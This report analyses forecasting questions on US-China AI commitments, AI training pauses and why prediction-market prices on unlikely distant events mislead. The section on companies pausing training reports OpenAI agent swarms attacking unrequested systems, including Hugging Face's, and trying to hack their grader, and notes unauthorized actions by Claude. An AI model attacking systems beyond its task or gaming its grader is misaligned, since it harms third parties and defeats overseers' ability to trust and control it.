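The two governments had held at least one round of AI talks before the summit began, which explains why both summit texts refer to the "next" exchange. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during trade talks in the United States. The spokesperson meant the first under the trade talks, since American and Chinese officials had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024. A question about the "first US–China AI dialogue" would therefore have at least two possible dates, and a third if its author counted only meetings after the September agreement.

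According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), China welcomed the arrangement and presented the talks as a way to develop the technology, whereas the American side had stressed serious incidents. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

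It is unclear whether the November round took place. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November. China's official account of the leaders' meeting two days later does not mention the dialogue, and neither does the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks on returning home. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have treated the leaders' conversation as the next exchange. A question with a deadline of 30 November would probably have resolved No for lack of evidence, unless its author had decided beforehand that a discussion between the presidents would count.

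### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that their agreement on military AI was among the trip's major achievements.

In an interview reported by AsiaOne, Bessent described the agreement in different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Letting a drone pick its own target in a border skirmish would break the first commitment but might be allowed under the others. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, because a person who only watches a screen is arguably involved.

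The Chinese account contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. This covers all AI, not only weapons, but it was a recommendation. The account uses the word "agreed" elsewhere, about drawing up an "action plan" for relations between the two countries, so its writers evidently distinguished what both sides accepted from what Xi proposed, including his points on AI.

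That doesn't prove Bessent wrong. The Chinese text is short and may leave out points the leaders settled in conversation. Bessent's version is also consistent with what Xi said, and China had already accepted human control over nuclear weapons. But China had declined to endorse the military AI text at A Coruña nine months earlier. Most likely, the presidents expressed similar views and the American side described this as an agreement. Neither government had explained how the arrangement would work by 28 November, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

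The Lima statement is the better-documented commitment because both governments put its nuclear pledge in writing. The military commitment covers far more, but so far only one government has vouched for it.

### The same events under different criteria

The results for these three events vary widely with what a question requires. The table applies five tests to each event, from easiest to hardest.

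| Test | Lima 2024: nuclear decisions | Washington 2026: dialogue and channel | Shenzhen 2026: military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agencies report an agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both governments' accounts of the meeting confirm it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both governments publish a single joint document | No | No | No |
| They commit to a shared safety benchmark | No | No | No |
| They conclude a treaty | No | No | No |

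Treaty questions, which the platforms have favoured, were not close to a Yes at any of the three meetings.

Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* has unusually detailed criteria. "Track 1" means talks between officials, as opposed to academics or retired diplomats. The market resolves Yes if the two governments issue a joint statement by the end of 2027 that commits them to a shared way of testing AI models for danger.

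Its definition of a joint statement is broad enough to include two separate texts if the governments release them within 24 hours of each other, the texts are identical or nearly so, and they refer to a common agreement from official talks. The Washington texts would have had a good chance of qualifying. They differ by a few words, and the Associated Press story carried by ABC News covered both by 6:47 on Saturday morning in the eastern United States, hours after the White House released its version. Under this rule, the third row of the table could change to Yes for September. It would stay No for Shenzhen, because a television interview is not an official text and the Chinese account does not match it.

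The rule on who must endorse the statement fits what happened less well. The market requires cabinet-level officials or their direct deputies. Its examples are the US secretaries of state and commerce and the national security adviser, and on the Chinese side the ministers of foreign affairs and of industry and the head of the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. But the 2026 talks took place under the trade negotiations, with the US Treasury secretary leading and China's commerce ministry reporting on them, and neither office is on the list. The Treasury secretary is a cabinet member, so an endorsement would probably count, but a holder of No shares could dispute that. The criteria date from April, when nobody could be sure which departments would run the dialogue.

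To meet the market's rule on content, a statement must refer to a particular set of tests, or commit the countries to develop one and specify its technical parameters, danger thresholds or a named method. A promise to work towards safety does not count, and neither does an agreement to recognise each other's separate standards, unless both countries adopt identical tests. If American and Chinese officials exchange best practices as Bessent hoped, that will not be enough for the market to resolve Yes.

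Manifold displayed a 25% chance, but apparently nobody had traded, so the figure doesn't represent a crowd's opinion. An automated system that turns research papers into forecasting questions generated the market and gave a written estimate of 7%. It added that some vaguer statement on AI was considerably more likely, which proved correct within six months.

Seven per cent is a much more sensible figure than 25%. With 632 days left, it implied a hazard rate of about 4.2% a year, and at that rate the chance would have fallen to roughly 4% by 5 December 2026. The forecast should be a little higher than that, because since the autumn an official dialogue has existed and Bessent has put model testing on its agenda, but it shouldn't be much higher. Trump said at the time of the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and the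 two governments have yet to publish even a definition of the incidents they promised to report to each other. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and a joint text on testing seems more likely then than in an ordinary month. But officials would need to agree on the tests first, and there is no public sign that they have begun.

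## Questions on a pause in frontier training after the 2023 open letter

The three US–China commitments concern how governments use AI and warn each other about it. None would stop a company from training a more powerful model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, had called for such a halt. It appeared eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it.

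The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to cover all key actors and to be verifiable by outsiders. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The laboratories kept training, and no government ordered them to stop.

### What forecasters expected after the letter

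Metaculus' *At the end of May 2023, will these individuals' signature be in* covered whether five executives would sign the open letter: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. None signed, and all five branches resolved No on 31 May 2023. The Community Prediction earned a baseline score of 82.5, the same as a steady forecast of about 11% for each executive. That probability looks high, since a pause would have required their own companies to stop frontier training.

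On 30 May, the day before the question resolved, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis did sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It didn't commit them to any particular action. A forecaster who knew only that the three were worried about AI could have got either question wrong.

There is no known question on whether a six-month pause would follow the letter. The closest is a Metaculus question on whether at least one of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would announce a pause on all training runs above a certain size by 1 January 2026, citing safety as the reason. A pause of any length would count, but stopping work on a single model would not. On 22 December 2024 the Community Prediction was 4%, with 81 forecasters.

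Manifold's copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, takes its result from Metaculus. It also stood at 4% in February 2025, with 59 traders. A version of the page archived in May shows 12%, but with only 57 traders and less trading, so the 12% is probably the older price. None of the three companies is known to have announced such a pause before the deadline, so both questions should have resolved No.

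Forecasters gave even lower odds to a government-imposed pause. In February 2025, Manifold displayed a 1% chance that government regulation would cause a global pause on cutting-edge AI research "by 2025". That could mean the start or the end of the year, but no such pause had begun by either date.

Traders on another Manifold market gave a 5% chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect on 1 January 2028. This condition is harder to meet than a pause at any time before that date, because a six-month pause in 2026, as long as the one proposed in the letter, would be over by then and the market would resolve No.

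### One word for several events

News reports and question titles use "pause" for four very different events. A training pause can be mandated, or companies can adopt one voluntarily. A blocked or withdrawn release keeps a finished model from users while training continues. A research halt stops work on one subject, such as breaking codes, and does not affect the training of general models. The 2023 letter called for a voluntary company pause, with a mandated pause as the fallback.

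Kalshi's contract on safety pauses has the broadest rules. Under its official terms, Kalshi pays holders of Yes if OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or Elon Musk's xAI pauses training or development of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The terms set no minimum length or size for the pause and don't require it to be voluntary, so a mandated pause would also count if one of these companies obeyed it. Withholding a finished model would not count unless work on the model also stopped.

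The official terms list the four companies and the New York Times as sources. A shorter version of the rules, in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, lists only the newspaper. This difference could decide the result, because the New York Times might never report a short pause that a company announces on its blog. Longterm Wiki describes the contract as effectively a bet on whether the newspaper will publish a certain kind of article. Traders also complained that companies routinely delay models for safety without declaring a pause.

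Solflare showed a 13% chance on 8 June 2026 that such a pause would happen before 2027. As is usual, the rules bar employees of the four companies and anyone with inside information from trading, which excludes the people most likely to know about an unannounced pause.

Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* requires a company with a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion to announce a concrete step before 2027 and give safety as the primary reason. Halting the training of a model, delaying a product or cutting research spending would all count. The market stood at 25% on 9 May 2026, with three traders.

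Only Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* specifies what a mandated pause must involve. For a Yes resolution, governments must prohibit training beyond some threshold, or limit computing power or capability in a way clearly meant to prevent AGI. The policy must be binding and have real means of enforcement, such as inspections, licences or control of chips. Either the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom must all take part, or a smaller coalition must adopt the moratorium and commit to enforcing it against everyone else with sanctions and credible threats of stronger measures. If the intention to enforce is unclear, the market resolves No.

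The table sets these contracts beside two from Polymarket that concern Anthropic alone.

| What would count as Yes | Deadline | Forecast | Displayed | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three laboratories pauses all training above some size | Before 2026 | 4% | Dec 2024 | Company pause |
| One of four companies pauses any AI work for safety (Kalshi) | Before 2027 | 13% | June 2026 | Company pause or research halt |
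| A large tech company pauses or limits AI for safety (Manifold) | Before 2027 | 25% | May 2026 | Company pause or delayed release |
| Anthropic pauses training (Polymarket) | End of Oct 2026 | 40% | 10 Oct 2026 | Company pause |
| US government removes another Anthropic model from public access (Polymarket) | End of 2026 | 31% | July 2026 | Withdrawn release |
| An international pause on large training runs is in effect (Manifold) | On 1 Jan 2028 | 5% | Feb 2025 | Mandated pause |
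| An international moratorium on AGI development (Manifold) | End of 2033 | 23% | Mar 2026 | Mandated pause |

Forecasts of "an AI pause" range from 4% to 40%, mostly because the contracts have different rules and deadlines. None of them is limited to the simplest kind of mandated pause, in which the US government alone orders American companies to stop training.

### A withdrawn release in June

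On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, called this a "pause in the deployment" of frontier AI. A week after the order, Mowshowitz put the chance that it would end by 1 July at slightly under 50%. It ended on 1 July, when both models became available again, so a market worded "by 1 July" would have resolved Yes, but one worded "before 1 July" would have resolved No.

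The order took finished models away from users but did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones, so it would not resolve the Kalshi contract, which requires a pause in development, training or research. It also would not resolve the Manifold market on large tech companies, because the government made the decision. The moratorium market requires a coalition and a rule about training or capability in general, so an order to one company does not meet its terms.

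According to Orrery's *The market moved*, the Polymarket price on 4 July implied a 31% chance that the government would remove public access to another Anthropic model in 2026, though traders had bet only about $10,000. If the daily risk had stayed the same and no removal had happened, the price should have fallen to about 5% by early December.

The episode is still relevant to a mandated pause. Forecasts based on treaties assume years of negotiation, but in this case a government used existing powers to stop the use of two frontier models. It allowed them again after 19 days.

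### Companies that stopped some training

By the end of the summer, companies themselves were pausing training. Amodei describes the incident that led to these pauses in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could have been catastrophic.

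OpenAI responded by committing to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Anthropic, whose models had been involved in similar but less severe incidents, paused training in some environments, the simulated settings where models practise. It told Axios it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes meant to contain its models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, also reported the pause.

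OpenAI's pause fits the Kalshi terms well, since a named company stopped part of its training for safety. Anthropic's pause is slightly less clear, because a strict reader could say that a model still training in other environments has not been paused. But the terms also cover pauses in development and "any other AI research", so the contract should probably have resolved Yes by September on either company's account. The 13% forecast from June would then score badly on Kalshi's wording, with a Brier score of 0.76, even though nothing like the pause in the 2023 letter had taken place.

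The same events would have failed the older Metaculus test even if its deadline had been a year later, because neither company announced that it was stopping all training runs above a certain size. The 4% forecast does not contradict the 13% forecast, since it was about something much rarer.

Anthropic announced a different kind of delay on 30 November. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. The company wanted to better protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. It also wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning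 how reliably it does what its developers intend. More than 100 technical employees moved from building models to this work. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the delay applies only to that model's pretraining and does not affect the company's other research and development. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) reports that Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

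This delay is close to a perfect Yes for the Manifold market on large tech companies. Anthropic announced it publicly, gave safety as the reason and named a concrete step. The company also met the size requirement by then, because it had listed its shares on 19 November in an offering that raised $81 billion, according to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*. In September Anthropic was still private and had no market capitalisation, so its earlier pause would have counted only if its annual revenue was above $50 billion or whoever resolved the market accepted a private valuation.

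The Kalshi contract's resolution is less certain here. Someone holding No could argue that a company can't pause a training run it hasn't started. The reply would be that Anthropic paused the model's development, which the terms also cover.

The delay is small compared with the 2023 letter's request that every laboratory stop for at least six months. Anthropic postponed one model by six weeks, but said it would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory in January. Its shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster for the business.

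### The 40% price on Anthropic

On 10 October, between these two announcements, a Polymarket post advertised a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reproduced the post.

That price was very high. A 40% chance over three weeks implies a hazard rate of about 17% a week. The Kalshi price in June implied a rate of about 25% a year for four companies together, or only a 1.4% chance of a pause in any given three weeks. Much had changed since June, and Anthropic had already paused some training once. Even so, the traders must have been reacting to very recent news, expecting a very loose reading of the rules, or trading in a thin market.

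24/7 Wall St. treated the price as the chance that Anthropic would halt training altogether, and warned of damage to chip makers and data centres. A temporary stop in a few training environments would not have caused that damage, but it might have counted as a pause. The advertisement gave no rules, trading volume or earlier prices, so readers can't tell from the 40% which of these events traders had in mind.

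No general halt to Anthropic's training in October is publicly known. The pretraining delay came a month after the deadline, so it would not count. If the rules required a new halt to all training, the contract should have resolved No, but a narrower pause could have been enough under rules like Kalshi's. Without the rules and the official result, the contract can't be scored, so its 40% should be left out of any average of how well markets forecast AI pauses.

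### Calls to slow down that stop short of a halt

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that its abilities would then grow faster than people could understand or control them. They wrote that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

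The 2026 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but they did not call for a pause. Those tools have to come first, since governments can't enforce a limit on training that they can't measure. Amodei could sign in 2026, after declining to sign in 2023, because the request stopped short of a pause. A question on whether he would "sign an open letter calling for a pause" should still resolve No.

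Amodei explained the change of mind in the September essay, arguing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI. Amodei argued that researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two because current models can deceive, cheat and hack. The essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that the United States seek coordination with China. But Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

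Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that rivals Altman and Musk both reacted favourably. Karpf objected that the industry should not police itself, especially on the advice of the company in the lead. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A joint pause might therefore require official permission, which would make it partly a government decision.

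At the turn of December the laboratories went further and asked for binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. According to Semblen's digest of the news coverage, the law would let regulators block unsafe training as well as unsafe releases, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's own trial period is only 14 days. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

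None of these letters, essays and proposals would resolve any of the contracts. If Congress passed a law letting a regulator block training runs, it would bring a mandated pause closer, but the law would not itself be a pause. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits.

Supporters of stronger measures found this inadequate. Semblen reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar renewed calls for their bill to ban superintelligent AI, and that a campaigner at the non-profit CivAI thought even the proposed waiting periods were too short. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with much of the proposed law but argued that Anthropic's standards remain far too low for a company that is itself racing to superintelligence.

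### A government request that stayed secret

On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) revealed that the Trump administration had asked frontier laboratories to pause one line of research. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The laboratories had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

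The discussions had been going on since the summer. It is unclear whether all the companies agreed to the pause. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

This was a request to halt research. If any company complied, the Kalshi contract could resolve Yes on this event alone, because its terms cover "any other AI research". Holders of No might argue that the reason was national security, not safety, but preventing the collapse of internet encryption is a safety reason in the ordinary sense. For months, however, only a small group of people could have known that the condition had been met, and they were not allowed to trade.

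Secrecy causes the same problem here as it did for forecasts about nuclear command systems. A government that dislikes open regulation may prefer to slow companies down in private, and contracts that rely on newspaper reports will then resolve No or late. Some of the models that the administration pulled back may never have been public, and those would not count for the Polymarket contract because the government can't remove public access that never existed.

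The table applies three of the contracts to the events of 2026. Its results are interpretations of the written rules, and the platforms' official decisions could differ.

| Event | Any safety pause at four companies (Kalshi) | Large tech company pauses or limits AI (Manifold) | International moratorium (Manifold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to withdraw two Anthropic models, June | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Yes | Depends on how the rule measures OpenAI's size | No |
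| Anthropic's pause in some training environments | Probably | Disputable | No |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | Probably | Yes | No |
| Employees' letter, executives' essays and proposals for laws | No | No | No |
| Request to pause encryption research | Yes, if a company complied | Only if a company announced it | No |

### What an international halt would require

Every entry in the last column is No, and the most detailed proposal for an international halt helps explain why. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The institute is a non-profit that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a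 threat to human survival.

The agreement would set limits based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and coalition monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and allow anyone to train freely below 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. GPT-4, the model the 2023 letter used as its limit, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times what the agreement would allow.

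To enforce the limits, governments would first have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. They would then track new chips from the factory and put inspectors in data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also have to restrict some research, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computing power.

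The halt would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore expect the coalition to persuade other states with benefits and, where necessary, sanctions. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. If it were reached, it would easily meet the conditions of the Manifold moratorium market.

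The market could also resolve Yes on a much weaker agreement. Under its terms, governments choose the threshold, so they could ban only training runs far larger than any company had planned. But they would still need to agree on monitoring and enforcement, and then go through the stages that delay any treaty.

A domestic halt is far simpler. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government could require American companies to slow down now, with hardly any preparation. Its first option is a temporary mandated pause on improving frontier models, including those used only internally, until better rules are ready. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for customers. One of the later rules would bar companies from using a model for AI research until some months,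 perhaps nine, after its training ended.

Lifland and colleagues also answer the objection that China would overtake the United States. They argue that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, which learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. This only partly answers the objection, because Chinese companies also do their own research. Neither proposal establishes how much a US pause would slow them.

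### Whether the low odds were right

The low forecasts on mandated pauses have been correct so far. No government had publicly ordered a halt to frontier training by early December 2026, and no global pause occurred that would have resolved the "by 2025" market to Yes. The summer's incidents were a weak test of whether a shock would bring drastic government action, because the damage was slight. AI agents broke into real companies' systems, and the resulting training pauses were short, partial and voluntary. A disaster that killed people might have a different effect.

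The positions of the two main governments also support low odds. President Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the November summit with Xi Jinping. The White House has accepted some safeguards. It has agreed to an incident channel with China and, according to Amodei, has published an accord in favour of placing evaluators inside companies. But these measures are meant to make continued development safer. Semblen reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, criticised Anthropic's draft law for setting a lower threshold for frontier models than Amodei's essay implied.

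At the November meeting Xi called for cooperation on safety but did not propose a training halt. Chinese academics have at least discussed the case for slowing down. Fudan University published a commentary on a call that Anthropic made in June, setting out the argument that AI that improves itself could advance faster than governments can intervene. A university commentary is not a statement of policy and does not show that Beijing is ready to negotiate. Other governments have their own reasons to hesitate. Germany's digital minister said in December that Europe was still catching up and should not have to slow down at its own expense.

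The case that the odds became too low in 2026 rests on the US government's actions at home. It forced the withdrawal of two frontier models, asked companies to stop a line of research, and privately held back several models, all without a treaty or a new law. The heads of leading laboratories now want regulators to have more power, including, in Amodei's plan, the power to block training. In early 2025 few forecasters would have expected all of this within two years. If the administration can stop a release within days, an order to stop a particular training run no longer seems far-fetched.

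This argument applies much more to a national order than to an international pause. In February 2025, the market on whether an international pause would be in effect on 1 January 2028 had a price of 5%. That implied a hazard rate of about 1.8% a year, and at that rate the forecast should have fallen to 1.9% by December 2026. If the events of 2026 tripled the rate, the forecast would be 5.6%, close to the original 5%. Even 5.6% is too high, because the pause would have to begin within 13 months, involve governments that have not started to negotiate one, and still be in effect on that date.

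The 23% forecast for a moratorium by the end of 2033 is harder to judge. It implies a rate of 3.4% a year, and eight years leave time for a disaster, new leaders and a negotiation. But only nine people had traded, and prices on distant events may be too high for reasons unrelated to traders' beliefs. There is no known market price for a US order that halts some frontier training before 2029, the question for which the evidence of 2026 matters most.

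## Why market prices on distant, unlikely events can mislead

Traders who think a price is too high can bet against the event, and their bets normally push the price down. But a bet against an unlikely event earns little, and the trader may have to wait years for the payout. Suppose Yes on a treaty contract costs $0.15 with four years to go, and a trader thinks the treaty has a 1% chance. The trader can buy No for $0.85 and will almost certainly collect $1. But $0.85 in a savings account at 4% a year would grow to about $0.994, slightly more than the No share's expected payout of $0.99. The trader therefore has no financial reason to bet, and the price can stay at $0.15, which implies a 15% chance.

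### How high the price can stay

Let P be the price of Yes, q the chance of a Yes resolution, r the yearly interest rate and T the years left. A No share costs 1 − P and pays 1 − q on average, so buying it beats saving only if

1 − q > (1 − P)(1 + r)^T.

Nobody with this belief gains by pushing the Yes price below

1 − (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T.

With q = 1%, r = 4% and T = 4, that is 1 − 0.99/1.170, or 15.4%.

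This is only a ceiling on the price. The price can reach 15% only if someone is willing to buy Yes at 15%. The same trader would buy Yes only below q/(1 + r)^T, or about 0.9%, and would not trade at any price between that and the ceiling. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, call this gap the no-trade region.

A few optimists can push up the price of an unlikely event, because betting on it ties up much less money than betting against it. Maresca (2026) explains this in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, using a model that Antweiler published in 2012. At a price of about 20 cents, a two-cent pricing error offers an 11.1% return to people who bet on the event but only 2.5% to people who bet against it, so optimists can justify the wait more easily than sceptics. When an event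 is likely, betting against it ties up less money, so the same effect pushes high prices down.

A market on something nearly impossible shows the effect most clearly. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that No traded at around $0.96 for months in 2025 in Polymarket's "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?". Buying No at that price and holding it until the market resolved earned about 4.2%. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that people staked some $3.3 million on the question over the year. The Yes price of about 4% mostly reflected the return traders wanted for tying up their money until the market resolved.

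The relevant interest rate can also be much higher than a bank's. The price of a Harris victory in Kentucky rose from 0.3% in late October 2024 to about 1.5% on the day of the US election. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* puts her real chance at 0.1% and attributes the rise to traders who had bet No and urgently needed cash for other election bets. Side bets can move a price too. According to Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket*, the price in the 2026 version of the Jesus market rose because people were betting in a second market on whether it would pass 5%.

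### The 13% price on a research pause

Kalshi's contract on a safety pause at four AI companies, whose broad terms cover any halt to AI research, had much less time to run. When Solflare showed it at 13% on 8 June 2026, its deadline was 207 days away. With q = 1% and r = 4%, the ceiling is

1 − 0.99/1.04^0.57 = 3.2%.

Waiting alone could explain the 13% pause price only if traders who believed in a 1% chance could earn about 26% a year elsewhere. CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?* reports a price of 2.1% for the Jesus market, which had almost the same deadline. That is close to the 2.2% that the formula allows for an impossible event. Waiting therefore does not explain about ten points of the pause price.

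Fees account for very little. Under the formula in River Markets' *Kalshi fees*, someone who accepts an existing offer at price P pays 7% of P(1 − P), which is 0.8 cents at a price of 13 cents. Thin trading could matter more if the 13% came from an old trade. The price can also differ from traders' average belief when they disagree. Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2006 model by Manski in which traders stake everything they have, and a price P is compatible with an average belief from P² to 2P − P². At 13%, the range is 1.7% to 24%.

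The simplest explanation is that traders thought the contract had a real chance of paying. In the formula, q is the chance that Kalshi resolves the contract Yes, not the chance of the pause that the 2023 letter called for. A trader who expected no such pause might still have feared that a minor halt would satisfy the terms. At r = 4%, a trader who put q at 11% or more had good reason not to bet against the contract at 13%. That estimate of q was reasonable, given that OpenAI's two-week training pause later appeared to meet the terms.

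### Interest on open positions

Both large exchanges now pay interest on some bets, which lowers the ceiling. Kalshi began paying 4.05% on cash and open positions on 10 October 2024, as it announced in *Great deal. Bad graphic design*. By 4 December 2026 the rate was 3.50%. It applied to positions in every market, but Kalshi paid it only to eligible users in the United States with an average monthly balance of at least $250.

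Polymarket followed in September 2025 with a much narrower scheme. In March 2026, Polymarket's *What are we doing?* listed 13 events eligible for 4% a year, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, and none about AI. In mid-2026, Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem* still described the eligible markets as a small, handpicked set.

If the platform pays the same interest rate as a savings account, the time cost disappears and the ceiling falls to q. If it pays half a percentage point less, which is roughly how Kalshi compares with a 4% savings account, a small cost remains. The table gives the ceiling for an event with a 1% chance.

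| Time left | No interest, savings at 4% | Platform pays 3.5%, savings at 4% | No interest, trader can earn 10% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.9% | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 year | 4.8% | 1.5% | 10% |
| 4 years | 15% | 3% | 32% |
| 8 years | 28% | 5% | 54% |

Kalshi already paid interest in June 2026, so for an eligible trader the ceiling on the pause contract was closer to 1.4% than 3.2%, which leaves even more of its 13% price unexplained. Polymarket paid no interest on its contract on a pause at Anthropic, but that contract had only three weeks to run, so waiting explains almost none of its 40% price.

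Quantcha gives an example of a price that nobody had reason to correct. With about nine months to go, the Seattle Seahawks' chance of winning the next Super Bowl stood at 8.5% on Kalshi and 10.5% on Polymarket. If Kalshi's price was right, a No share on Polymarket was two cents too cheap, but a buyer would have given up nearly three cents in interest by holding it for nine months. The arithmetic is correct, though Quantcha's founder, who wrote the post, has an interest in the subject as a seller of products to traders.

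It is too early to measure from real trading how much paying interest helps on contracts that run for years. Maresca instead simulated markets with language models as traders and compared a wait of four days with one of two years. The longer wait moved prices by 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in an extension of Antweiler's model. Interest removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. The simulated traders had the same information at both horizons, which isolates the effect of waiting. But language models may trade more rationally than people, and real markets also attract gamblers.

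Intrade, an earlier exchange, had less success with paying interest. It paid bank-rate interest on balances above $20,000, yet Page and Clemen still found larger errors on longer contracts. They suggest that good traders could earn more than the bank rate by betting repeatedly, so the interest doesn't compensate them for the bets they miss while their money is in a long contract.

### The same problem in play money

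Traders can't put a play currency in a savings account, so they give up no interest by betting it. In a comment on *Don't interpret prediction market prices as probabilities*, the founder of a former real-money market argued that a well-designed virtual economy works much better for this reason. But traders on Manifold still can't use the mana in a long bet for other bets. The rate r is then the return a trader could earn elsewhere on the site, which can be far more than 4% for a skilled trader.

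Manifold's market on an international moratorium on frontier AGI development stood at 23% in March 2026, with nearly eight years to run. A trader who believed the chance was 1% could expect to earn only 3.3% a year by betting against it, and would have had no reason to do so if other markets offered the same return. The price is therefore little evidence that anyone thought the chance was near 23%, and the hazard rate it implies may be far too high.

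The wait for a payout doesn't explain every odd price on Manifold. Traders could have earned about 20% a year from the two contradictory markets on a global AI watchdog without having to predict anything.

### What trading records show

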